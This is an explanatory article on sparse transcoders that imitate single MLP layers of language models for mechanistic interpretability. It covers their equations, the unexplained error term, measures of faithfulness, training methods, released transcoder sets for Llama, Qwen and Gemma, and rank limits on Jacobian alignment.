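# Sparse transcoders for a single MLP layer and the error they leave unexplained

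## What a transcoder replaces and what it leaves over

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate one layer of a language model. It takes the same input as the layer and produces nearly the same output, but only a few dozen or a few hundred of its many thousands of hidden units are active at any moment. People can often say what one of these units responds to, such as Polish surnames or semicolons inside citations. A transcoder thus turns the work of a layer, which is hard to read directly, into a short list of contributions that a person can name. Transcoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

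A transcoder never reproduces the layer's output exactly. Researchers call the part it misses the error term. None of the named contributions covers this term, so how much the transcoder explains about the layer depends on what the error term contains.

### The MLP layer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still widely used in interpretability research, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, called a "feed-forward network" in many papers), which processes each position separately.

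Both layers add their output to the vector and overwrite nothing. If x is a token's vector just before the MLP layer, the vector just after it is x + MLP(x). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write out the whole model in this way, and a useful fact follows: the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. This running sum is the residual stream. (In the Pythia family of open models the attention and MLP layers of a block take the same input and run in parallel, but both outputs still go into the sum.)

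In its plain form the MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

W_in is a matrix with one row for each neuron. The layer takes the dot product of x with every row, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function σ to get each neuron's activation. A simple choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron also has a column in W_out, and the layer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus a fixed bias. So a neuron amounts to two vectors, one that determines when it is active and one that it adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

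Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the open model families from Meta, Alibaba and Google, use a gated form that Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊗ W_up x)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. This form has three matrices where the plain form has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to compare the two fairly. The model families differ in σ. Llama and Qwen use SwiGLU, in which σ(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a smooth relative of ReLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). Gemma uses GELU, another smooth relative of ReLU (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026).

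For transcoders, the multiplication matters more than the choice of σ. A gated neuron has two input vectors, one for the gate and one for the value, and its activation is the gate times the value. The value can be negative, so the same neuron may add its output vector on one token and subtract it on another. Each hidden unit in a standard transcoder has only one input vector and computes no such product, so a transcoder for a Llama layer must approximate products using sums of simpler units.

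### From neurons to features

Listing what each neuron responds to mostly fails to explain the layer, even though the layer's output is a sum over neurons. Neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron tends to be active on many unrelated concepts, so a researcher learns little from knowing that it is active. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes it as widely recognised that most neurons are like this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out one suspected cause, called superposition. In superposition, a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

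The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, was the first widely used way around this. An SAE reconstructs a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned set. In a made-up example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE might break down the model's vector on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into a feature for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports.

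An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how the MLP layer computed its output vector from its input vector. Suppose a researcher has one SAE before the layer and another after it, and finds that on one sentence a "Polish surname" feature before the layer is needed for a certain feature after it. The experiment doesn't show whether an English surname would have worked as well, or whether the later feature is inactive on other sentences where the Polish feature is active. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between the two sets of features, and the connection through them changes from one input to the next.

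A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE, but its target is the layer's output, which it must predict from the layer's input. It therefore stands in for the layer itself. Dunefsky and colleagues show what this buys. Take a feature i in the transcoder of an early layer and a feature j in the transcoder of a later one. The direct contribution of i to the input of j, on a given token, is

(activation of i) × (output vector of i · input vector of j)

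The first factor depends on the text, but the second depends only on the weights, so a researcher can find which earlier features can drive feature j without running the model. The same method works for tokens in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest direct effect were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

They also tried this blind. They picked features at random from a transcoder in the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and forbade themselves to look at the text on which the features were active. For one feature, the strongest contributions led back to earlier features for semicolons, for years such as 1973, for surnames and for an opening bracket. They guessed that it was a feature for semicolons inside citations in brackets. Then they looked at the text, and the guess was right. (The method takes for granted where the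 attention layers attend, so it explains only part of the path.)

Li, Marks and Mueller included transcoders in a 2023 code repository under the name "MLP stretchers". Templeton and colleagues proposed them again in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), but could not yet say whether the features were better or worse than an SAE's. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda later ran the first proper tests, on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

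### The equations and the error term

The basic transcoder consists of two equations:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP layer and z(x) is a long list of activations, one for each feature. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i, which determines when the feature is active and how strongly. Column i of W_dec is its decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the output. In other words

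TC(x) = b_dec + Σ_i z_i(x) dec_i

where dec_i is the decoder vector of feature i. Almost all of the z_i(x) are zero on any one token, so the sum has few terms.

A transcoder is also a plain MLP layer, with ReLU as its nonlinearity, but it has far more hidden units, or features, than the original layer, and very few of them are active at once. Training rewards a close match to the original layer's output and keeps the features sparse by penalising or capping their activity. Some versions replace ReLU to help enforce this sparsity.

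The error term is whatever remains:

e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

Moving TC(x) to the other side gives

MLP(x) = TC(x) + e(x)

This equation holds exactly for every input because it rearranges the definition of e(x). It would also hold for a transcoder with random weights, or for one that always output zero, in which case e(x) would be the layer's entire output. So the equation is no evidence that a transcoder is any good. It is useful because it divides everything the layer adds to the residual stream between the sum over features and e(x). The list of features is close to a complete account of the layer's output if e(x) is noise that has no effect on later layers. But if some of the model's answers depend on e(x), the list leaves out something that affects those answers, and a small average error does not make that omission harmless.

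Like the other two, e(x) is a function of the input, but it has no separate formula. The only way to compute it is to run the original layer and subtract the transcoder's output. Ameisen and colleagues do this when they draw a circuit as a graph for a particular prompt. Each error term becomes an error node, a fixed vector that feeds into later parts of the graph and has no inputs. With these nodes in place, and with attention and normalisation frozen at their original values, the substitute model exactly reproduces the original's activations and outputs on that prompt, because the error nodes supply the difference. Researchers often call this kind of remainder "dark matter".

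### Measuring the error

Any figure for the size of the error needs two others beside it. The width is the total number of features in the transcoder. L0 is the average number that are active on a token:

L0 = E[number of features i with z_i(x) > 0]

where E stands for the average over the tokens of some test text. Some of the transcoders of Paulo and colleagues have 32,768 features with 32 active at a time, about one in a thousand. A transcoder with a higher L0 has more terms with which to match each output, so a lower error at a higher L0 may be no improvement.

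The most direct measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = E‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² / E‖MLP(x) − m‖²

The bars denote the length of a vector, and m is the layer's average output. The FVU is 0 for a perfect transcoder and 1 for one that ignores its input and always outputs m.

Suppose the layer's outputs have two entries and average to zero over the text. On one token, the layer outputs (3, 4) and the transcoder outputs (3, 3). The error is (0, 1), which has a squared length of 1, while the layer's output has a squared length of 9 + 16 = 25. The squared error is therefore 4% of the output's squared length. A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 4% means that the ratio is the same when the squared errors and the squared lengths are each summed over all tokens in the text.

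Published error figures aren't always directly comparable, because some use squared lengths and others use plain lengths. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives both the explained variance, which is 1 − FVU, and a ratio of plain lengths. For the token above, the same error would give an explained variance of 96% and a plain-length ratio of 1/5, or 20%. FVU also depends on the layer's mean output. If the mean were (3, 2) instead of zero, the output (3, 4) would differ from it by only (0, 2), and the same error would give an FVU of 1/4, or 25%.

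A deeper limitation of FVU is that it weights every direction equally, while the rest of the model depends on some directions more than others. The error of (0, 1) would have no effect if later layers ignored the second entry, but if they relied on it heavily, an error of 4% could be enough to change the model's answer. To measure the effect, researchers replace the MLP layer with the transcoder and examine the model's predictions.

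A language model's prediction is a probability for every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Write P for the original model's probabilities and Q for those of the altered model. Then

loss increase = E[−log Q(next token)] − E[−log P(next token)]

If the correct token's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45, for example, the loss on that token rises by about 0.105. Dunefsky and colleagues also record the loss when the layer's output is always its average m, as a rough measure of how badly the model would do without the layer's computation. This comparison is useful because even a poor transcoder causes only a small loss increase when the model barely needs the layer.

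The loss increase takes account only of the token that came next. The KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities in full:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

where t runs over the vocabulary; researchers then average the result over positions in the text. It is zero only if P and Q are identical. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens with original probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which the transcoder changes to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token is the one that comes next, the loss has not moved. The KL divergence is about 0.04, because the model's view of the other two has changed. Over a long text, gains on some tokens can also cancel losses on others in the average loss, and this can't happen with the KL divergence, which is never negative.

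*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses "reconstruction" for how closely the transcoder's output matches the layer's and "replacement" for how closely the altered model's predictions match the original's. It reports that the two can diverge.

### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

FVU, loss increase and KL divergence all measure output faithfulness. They compare the transcoder's output with the layer's, or the altered model's predictions with the original's. Mechanistic faithfulness is agreement in how the output is computed. Olah (2025) explains the distinction in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with the example of sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list using different steps.

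Sorting a hand of cards shows why this matters. One player takes the cards in the order they were dealt and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Another repeatedly picks the lowest unsorted card and lays it down after the previous one. Both always end up with the same sorted hand, so someone who saw only the finished hands couldn't tell the methods apart. If someone adds a two to the unsorted cards after each player has laid out five cards, none of them a two, the results differ. The first player inserts the two at the front and finishes with a sorted hand, while the second picks it up as the lowest card left, lays it down sixth, and finishes with a hand out of order.

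Ameisen and colleagues test mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing the replacement model and the original in the same way and checking whether the effects match. They point out that even a transcoder with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function, whose outputs differ from the original's on unusual inputs. Olah adds that SAEs carry less of this risk. An SAE's features describe a vector, and if they reproduce it and are interpretable, they are a valid description of what it contains. A transcoder's features also describe how one vector is computed from another, and that description can be wrong even when every feature is interpretable and the error is small.

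A transcoder has to produce the right output after a single nonlinear step, and Olah thinks this considerably limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the original layer's. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. The argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features also contribute to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which such transcoders replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that produces the same behaviour. A single-layer transcoder can't skip layers this way, but Olah's note also constructs a case where one gets the mechanism wrong within its own layer.

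One can check part of this without disturbing a whole model, using the Jacobian. For a function f that turns one vector into another, the Jacobian J_f(x) is the table of its first derivatives at x. The entry in row a and column b is

∂f_a(x) / ∂x_b

which is the rate at which output entry a changes when input entry b changes slightly. For a transcoder the table is easy to write down. Each active feature contributes the product of its decoder vector and its encoder vector, and inactive features contribute nothing:

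J_TC(x) = Σ dec_i enc_iᵀ, over the features i active at x

A plain MLP layer with ReLU has a Jacobian of the same form, with active neurons in place of active features. So the Jacobian gives information about which inputs the layer connects to which outputs, and it doesn't depend on the order or scaling of the hidden units.

There are two common ways to compare the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. Olah uses the squared Frobenius norm of their difference, ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖², which is the sum of the squares of all its entries. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each read as one long vector:

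alignment = ⟨J_MLP, J_TC⟩ / (‖J_MLP‖ ‖J_TC‖)

It is 1 if they are the same up to a positive scale factor and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Because e(x) is MLP(x) − TC(x), the difference between the Jacobians is the Jacobian of the error term, which can be large even when the error is small. For example, if the input is a single number and the error is 0.01 sin(1000x), the error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. A transcoder with that error would score very well on FVU, but its response to a slight change in the input could still be badly wrong.

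A perfect score may not be ideal, however. Olah expects superposition to blur the Jacobian of a real layer. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, activating it produces one strong connection of its own and nine weak ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. He would not want a transcoder to copy the weak connections.

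## Training a transcoder on one layer of an open model

A transcoder is usually trained to match the layer's outputs using few active features. The loss has no term for the Jacobian or any other measure of how the layer computes its output, so any mechanistic faithfulness is a by-product of that training. Training also requires access to the model's internal activations, so most researchers use open models, whose weights anyone can download.

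### Recording inputs and outputs

The researcher starts by choosing a layer. Dunefsky and colleagues picked layer 15 of Pythia-410M when they wanted to judge by eye how interpretable a transcoder's features were. They expected it to be late enough for complex features, but not so late that most features would be about which token comes next. Circuit tracing needs a transcoder at every layer, each trained separately. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained one for every MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to find out whether the circuits behind a wrong step of reasoning look different from those behind a correct one.

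The researcher then runs text through the model without changing its weights and records, at each token position, the vector that enters the MLP layer and the vector that leaves it. The transcoder is trained only on these pairs.

The transcoder's input can be recorded before or after normalisation, a step that the expression x + MLP(x) leaves out. Transformers normalise the residual stream by rescaling each vector to a standard size before the MLP layer receives it. Dunefsky and colleagues record the input after this step. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a study of whether Qwen-3 models settle on a word before they reach it, uses transcoders whose input was recorded at the same point. These transcoders have to imitate only the MLP layer. A transcoder that took the vector from before normalisation would also have to reproduce a division by the vector's size,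 which no linear map can do.

The normalisation also matters when tracing circuits, because an earlier feature's output passes through it before reaching a later feature. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this step as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after. A simple product then still approximates the direct contribution of one feature to another.

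Zhao and colleagues' main text gives the target as the MLP layer's output, but their appendix describes it as the residual stream after the layer, which would be x + MLP(x). Adding x usually increases the target's variance, so the same error would give a lower FVU. A reader would need to know which target an FVU figure refers to.

The amount of training text has grown greatly. Dunefsky and colleagues used 60 million tokens of web pages, in windows of 128 tokens. Paulo and colleagues used 8 billion tokens in windows of 2,049, and Zhao and colleagues used 10 billion. Zhao and colleagues also discarded the vectors at the special token that opens each text, because these made training unstable. The instability may arise because vectors at that position are often far larger than the rest, and squared error gives large vectors a heavy weight.

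Because their model was a chat model, Zhao and colleagues tried further training on a million real chatbot conversations. Detection of wrong reasoning steps improved slightly on school mathematics problems and got slightly worse on arithmetic expressions. This tests usefulness for only one task, so it gives little evidence about whether the error term on chat text became smaller.

### The L1 penalty

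Dunefsky and colleagues train with the loss

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second is the L1 norm of the activations, which equals their sum because ReLU outputs are never negative. λ controls the trade-off between reducing the error and reducing the activations.

The loss penalises the L1 norm, the sum of the features' absolute activations, although L0, the number of active features, seems a more natural choice. Training lowers the loss by making small adjustments to the weights, which almost never change the number of active features. They do change the L1 norm, so penalising it gives training a direction to follow.

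The substitution has a side effect. Take a single feature whose decoder vector has length one, and suppose that an activation of a would match the output best. The training minimises

(a − z)² + λz

and the minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature that should have an activation of 1 gets 0.9, and one that should have 0.05 gets nothing. Removing weak features is what the penalty is for. Shrinking the strong ones as well is a cost, and it adds to the error term even where the transcoder has found the right feature.

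Training can also lower the loss without making the activations sparser, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector halves the L1 penalty but leaves the output unchanged. Researchers commonly prevent this by fixing each decoder vector at length one. Zhao and colleagues do this too, although their transcoder has no L1 penalty.

The biggest practical difficulty is that L0 can't be worked out from λ alone. One of Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders for Pythia-410M, trained with λ = 0.000055, had about 44 active features per token. To get a different L0, they had to change λ, retrain and count again. This was feasible because one run on a single A100 data-centre GPU took between half an hour for GPT-2 small and three and a half hours for Pythia-1.4B. Their search for good settings for the GPT-2 small transcoders took about 200 runs.

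### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the L0 directly instead of searching for a penalty coefficient that produces it. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it for SAEs, and Paulo and colleagues applied it to transcoders with k set to 32, 64 or 128. The loss is only the squared error, so no penalty shrinks the activations.

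TopK allows every token the same number of features, even though a comma in a list probably needs fewer than a rare surname. BatchTopK instead applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the kB largest activations across B tokens. The average per token is still k, but individual tokens can have more or fewer.

Suppose k is 2, the batch has two tokens, and there are four features. Their activations are 9, 7, 6 and 1 on the first token, and 3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on the second. TopK keeps 9 and 7 on the first token and 3 and 0.5 on the second, so it discards a 6 but keeps a 0.5. BatchTopK keeps 9, 7, 6 and 3.

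In BatchTopK, a feature's activity on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. This dependence would make no sense in an account of what the layer does, so after training, researchers replace the comparison across the batch with a fixed threshold chosen to give about the same L0.

JumpReLU uses thresholds from the start. Each feature i has its own threshold θ_i, which training adjusts along with the weights:

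JumpReLU(z_i) = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

With every threshold at 2, JumpReLU would keep the same four activations as BatchTopK in the example, but it would compare each one only with its threshold, independently of the others. Activations above the threshold pass through at full size, so there is no shrinkage here either. Training is difficult because a slight change to a threshold usually doesn't change the output. The standard method uses an approximate gradient for activations close to the threshold and penalises the number of active features directly. As with L1, the researcher sets the penalty strength and finds out the L0 afterwards.

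### Initialisation and dead features

The starting weights matter because they can leave some features permanently inactive. Researchers call these features dead. A feature that is inactive on every token contributes nothing to the output, so adjusting it would not lower the error and training does not change it. TopK can worsen this problem because a feature must be more active than nearly all the others on some token before training adjusts it.

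Zhao and colleagues revived features that had been inactive for 10 million tokens by adding a loss term, weighted at 1/32, that forces them to activate. Dunefsky and colleagues did not revive inactive features, and Paulo and colleagues added no extra loss terms. A transcoder's width is therefore only an upper limit on its number of live features, which may differ a lot between two transcoders of the same width.

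Paulo and colleagues start with all decoder vectors at zero and the output bias at the average of the layer's outputs. The FVU is therefore exactly 1 before the first step. On the first step only the output side changes, because a change to an encoder vector has no effect while its decoder vector is zero. (It is also possible to start from the vectors of the layer's own neurons.)

### The skip transcoder

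Paulo and colleagues also changed the architecture. Their skip transcoder computes

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder matrices under other names. W_skip is new. It is a square matrix that maps the layer's input directly to its output, with no nonlinearity or sparsity, and it starts at zero like the decoder. It was added because a few active features can only provide a low-rank linear map, while the MLP layer's own map usually has a much higher rank.

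They minimise the mean squared error. For Pythia they use the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text Pythia was trained on, and for Llama and Gemma they use 8 billion tokens of RedPajama v2, a public collection of web text. Each step uses 64 sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a run has about 61,000 steps. The optimiser is Adam, a standard algorithm that Dunefsky and colleagues also used.

With the extra matrix, the layer's output has one more part:

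MLP(x) = (sum over features) + W_skip x + b₂ + e(x)

A lower error for a skip transcoder therefore doesn't mean that its features explain more. W_skip x may account for some of what used to be in the error term, and that part of the output isn't attributed to any feature.

Paulo and colleagues report that adding the skip connection does not make a transcoder's features less interpretable. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature from examples of text, then use the explanation to tell texts on which the feature is active from texts on which it isn't. For a Pythia-160M transcoder with 32 active features, the language model was right 78.7% of the time without the skip connection and 80.9% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores do not cover W_skip. They leave its interpretation to future work and suggest that one might break the matrix down into its main directions.

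W_skip is at least the same matrix on every token, which makes it easier to handle than the error term. In a circuit, an earlier feature i can now reach a later feature j by an extra route through the skip connection of a layer in between. If normalisation is a constant factor, the contribution by this route is, up to that factor,

(activation of i) × (enc_j · W_skip dec_i)

Everything after the activation depends only on weights, as it did for the direct route. A researcher can trace an effect through W_skip without being able to explain what the matrix does.

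### How large a transcoder is

Suppose a researcher trains a transcoder of width 131,072 on one MLP layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, a mid-sized model. Its residual stream has 3,584 entries. The encoder needs one vector of that length for each feature, and so does the decoder:

2 × 131,072 × 3,584 ≈ 940 million weights

The layer itself is of the gated kind, with three matrices and 18,944 neurons:

3 × 18,944 × 3,584 ≈ 204 million weights

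The transcoder has about 4.6 times as many weights as the layer it is meant to explain. A skip connection would add another 13 million weights, which hardly changes the ratio. The ratio is higher for GPT-2 small, where Dunefsky and colleagues made the transcoder 32 times as wide as the residual stream. This gives it 24,576 features for a layer of 3,072 neurons, and eight times as many weights as the layer.

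By this measure, a transcoder does not simplify the layer. Its complete description is longer than the layer's, and running it takes more computation because finding the active features requires comparing the input with all 131,072 encoder vectors.

The transcoder's computation is simpler to describe than the layer's when the description covers a single token. With 32 active features, the transcoder's output is a sum of 32 terms and a bias, and the encoder and decoder vectors for those features contain about 229,000 weights, roughly a thousandth of the number in the layer. The layer's own output is a sum over 18,944 neurons, few of which are exactly zero. The shorter description helps someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt.

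The transcoder is less obviously useful to someone who wants to understand the whole layer. They would have to make sense of 131,072 features, about seven times the number of neurons, which is worthwhile only if features are much easier to understand than neurons and their labels are accurate. A label like "Polish surnames" summarizes an encoder vector of thousands of numbers, and any mistake in that summary makes the explanation less accurate without increasing the error term.

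The number of weights grows quickly when every layer of a model gets a transcoder. The open transcoders for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer, whatever the size of the model. The full set for the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 entries, has about 67 billion weights. The set for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, has about 9.4 billion, more than fifteen times as many as the model. Hanna and Ameisen recommend having 3 terabytes of free disk space to repeat their experiments.

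### Released transcoders for Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Few research groups want to pay to train their own transcoders, so most studies of circuits in open models rely on a few released sets.

| Transcoders | Model | Width | How sparsity is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues (skip) | Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | TopK, k = 32 |
| Paulo and colleagues (skip) | Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | TopK, k = 32 |
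| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 131,072 | TopK, k = 128 |
| Set used by Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | 163,840 | ReLU |

Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the Llama 3.2 1B transcoders with their paper and promised to upload the others. They also published the clearest measure of quality among these sets, a loss increase of 1.00% for the Llama transcoders and 0.53% for the Gemma ones.

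Zhao and colleagues' account of training transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives loss curves for selected layers as evidence of fit. The curves flatten after about 4,000 steps, which suggests that longer training would have helped little. But a loss can level off while still high, and the curves can't be converted to an FVU without the variance of the layer's output. A classifier using circuits built from the transcoders identified incorrect arithmetic steps much better than methods using the model's output probabilities or raw activations. Its inputs included the amount of influence from the error nodes, however, so its success can't be credited to the features alone.

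The Qwen-3 set covers five model sizes. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released it in August 2025, according to *Qwen3-4B*, a page on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. For one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, Neuronpedia's *10-TRANSCODER-HP* lists a version of the Pile as the dataset and a context of 8,192 tokens. On the download page, mwhanna's *Qwen-3 Transcoders*, only the sets for the 0.6B, 1.7B and 14B models are labeled "lowl0", with no number given. Hanna and Ameisen's description of the transcoders gives their width, activation function and input location, but not their L0 or error.

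Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, give figures for four of the five sizes. They replaced the MLP layers and checked whether the model's most probable next token stayed the same, on 150 prompts for each size. It did in 97.3% to 98.7% of cases, and the KL divergence was between 0.0004 and 0.0026. If they used the transcoders' outputs without correcting the errors, it would be extraordinary for small errors in dozens of layers to have so little effect on the predictions. But when they build circuits, their replacement model includes error nodes, which make the match exact apart from rounding, and their description of the test doesn't make clear whether they included these nodes there too. The low-L0 sets also did slightly better than the others, which is a little suspicious because fewer active features normally mean a larger error, though the models differ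 in size and this may be a coincidence. Either way, the figures are not a safe measure of what the transcoders miss.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 in 2025. Mao and colleagues used its transcoders for the 1B and 4B models to check whether their Qwen-3 findings held in another model family.

Several other releases are cross-layer transcoders, which don't describe a single layer on its own. Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, announced open ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025) offers them for the two smallest Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen note that cross-layer transcoders generally need fewer active features to reach the same error, but take more computation to train and more memory to run.

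Without error figures, a finding about the model itself can remain undecided. One of Hanna and Ameisen's tests used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to work out the remaining number before it can choose between "is" and "are". They often found features representing that number when it was 1, less often when it was 2 or 3, and even less often when it was higher. They could not tell whether Qwen-3 has special representations only for the smallest numbers, which are also the most common in text, or has them for larger numbers too and the transcoders miss them.

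## What a sparse replacement can represent in principle

A wider transcoder or a longer training run might recover features that the released sets miss, such as features for larger numbers in Qwen-3. But training can't remove all of the error, because a transcoder with few active features can respond to small changes in its input in only a few independent ways, while the MLP layer can respond in thousands.

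### The rank of a transcoder's local map

A small enough change to the transcoder's input on a token usually leaves the same features active, and as long as it does, the transcoder is a linear map plus a constant. The matrix M of this map is the transcoder's Jacobian, the sum of dec_i enc_iᵀ over the active features. Each term has rank one, so it responds to the input along only one direction and produces output along only one direction. The rank of M is therefore at most the number of active features on that token, which averages L0 across tokens.

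A transcoder with 64 active features for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose vectors have 3,584 entries, has at least 3,520 independent input directions along which a small change does not affect its output. The MLP layer need not have any such directions, because its Jacobian can have a rank of 3,584. Paulo and colleagues describe this contrast geometrically for ReLU layers. The neurons' on/off patterns divide the input space into regions called polytopes, and the layer is a single linear map of relatively high rank within each one. A transcoder also divides the input space into regions, but its map in each region has low rank.

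Let δ be a small change along one of the directions that the transcoder ignores. TC(x + δ) then equals TC(x), and so

e(x + δ) − e(x) = MLP(x + δ) − MLP(x)

If adding δ to the input x doesn't change the transcoder's output, the layer's entire response to δ ends up in the error term. The error can be zero at x, but it can't be zero everywhere around x unless such changes also leave the layer's output the same.

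### The ceiling on Jacobian alignment

How good can the transcoder's Jacobian be, given its rank? The singular value decomposition answers this exactly. It writes the layer's Jacobian J at a given input as

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v_i are orthonormal, and so are the u_i. A small change to the input along v_i produces a change in the output along u_i that is σ_i times as large. The σ_i are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest, and their squares sum to ‖J‖².

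Now let B be any matrix of rank at most k, with singular values β₁ to β_k. Two standard inequalities, von Neumann's trace inequality and then Cauchy–Schwarz, give

⟨J, B⟩ ≤ Σ_{i≤k} σ_i β_i ≤ √(Σ_{i≤k} σ_i²) · ‖B‖

Dividing by ‖J‖ ‖B‖ turns the left side into the alignment:

alignment ≤ √( Σ_{i≤k} σ_i² / Σ_i σ_i² )

The first k terms of the decomposition of J reach this upper bound, so it cannot be lowered. For a transcoder, k is the number of active features.

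The ceiling is lowest when all the singular values are equal. With 3,584 equal values and 64 active features, it is √(64/3,584), or about 0.13, and doubling the number of active features raises it only to 0.19. The singular values of real layers decay, and the ceiling depends strongly on how fast. With 3,584 values and 64 active features, it would be about 0.74 if σ_i fell in proportion to 1/√i, and above 0.99 if σ_i fell in proportion to 1/i.

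*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures this decay by effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the shares σ_i² / Σσ². The effective rank equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. It is about 436 out of 4,096 for the last block of Llama 3.1 8B, and about 4,006 for the last block of an OLMo model before any training. Training therefore seems to cause most of the decay. An effective rank of 436 puts the ceiling for 64 active features at 0.38 or higher, compared with 0.125 if all 4,096 values were equal. These figures describe a whole block, including attention and the residual stream that passes through it, so the MLP layer's own ceiling may be quite different.

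*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* computes the ceiling for the MLP layers in Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. As a control, it keeps only the layer's most active neurons on each token, as many as the transcoder has active features. Like a transcoder feature, a single neuron contributes a rank-one matrix to the Jacobian, even in a gated layer, so the same ceiling applies. In late layers, the neurons' alignment came most of the way to the ceiling, and the transcoders' alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 below that of the neurons. The rank limit can't explain this gap because it applies to both replacements. Something else about how transcoders are built or trained must also lower their alignment.

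### When the rank limit causes output error

A low ceiling on alignment doesn't imply a large error on text, because the active features change from one token to the next. Suppose the layer returns its input unchanged and only ever receives the 3,584 vectors with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. A transcoder with one feature for each vector, and a threshold of 0.5 on every feature, reproduces the layer's outputs exactly with one active feature at a time, so its FVU is zero. But its Jacobian has rank one, while the layer's has rank 3,584, so its response to almost any small change in the input is wrong. The alignment is 1/√3,584, or about 0.017.

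The answer depends on whether real inputs have this structure. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) proves one theorem for inputs without it and another for inputs with it. Both theorems concern mixtures of experts, layers made of many small networks (the experts), only a few of which are active on any token. A TopK transcoder is essentially a mixture in which every expert is a single feature.

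Sparse mixtures can't closely approximate even the identity function if the inputs come from a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, the active neurons number fewer than half the input's dimensions, and there are not too many possible combinations of experts. While one set of experts is active, the output depends only on a low-dimensional projection of the input, which loses information that the identity function has to return. The mixture could avoid this only by dividing the input space into regions so thin that almost no input falls into any one of them.

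The result reverses if every input is a combination of at most k vectors from a fixed dictionary and those vectors are nearly perpendicular. One rank-one expert per dictionary vector, with k active at a time, is then enough to approximate any linear map, and the error shrinks as the vectors get closer to perpendicular. Boix-Adsera extends this from linear maps to certain polynomials.

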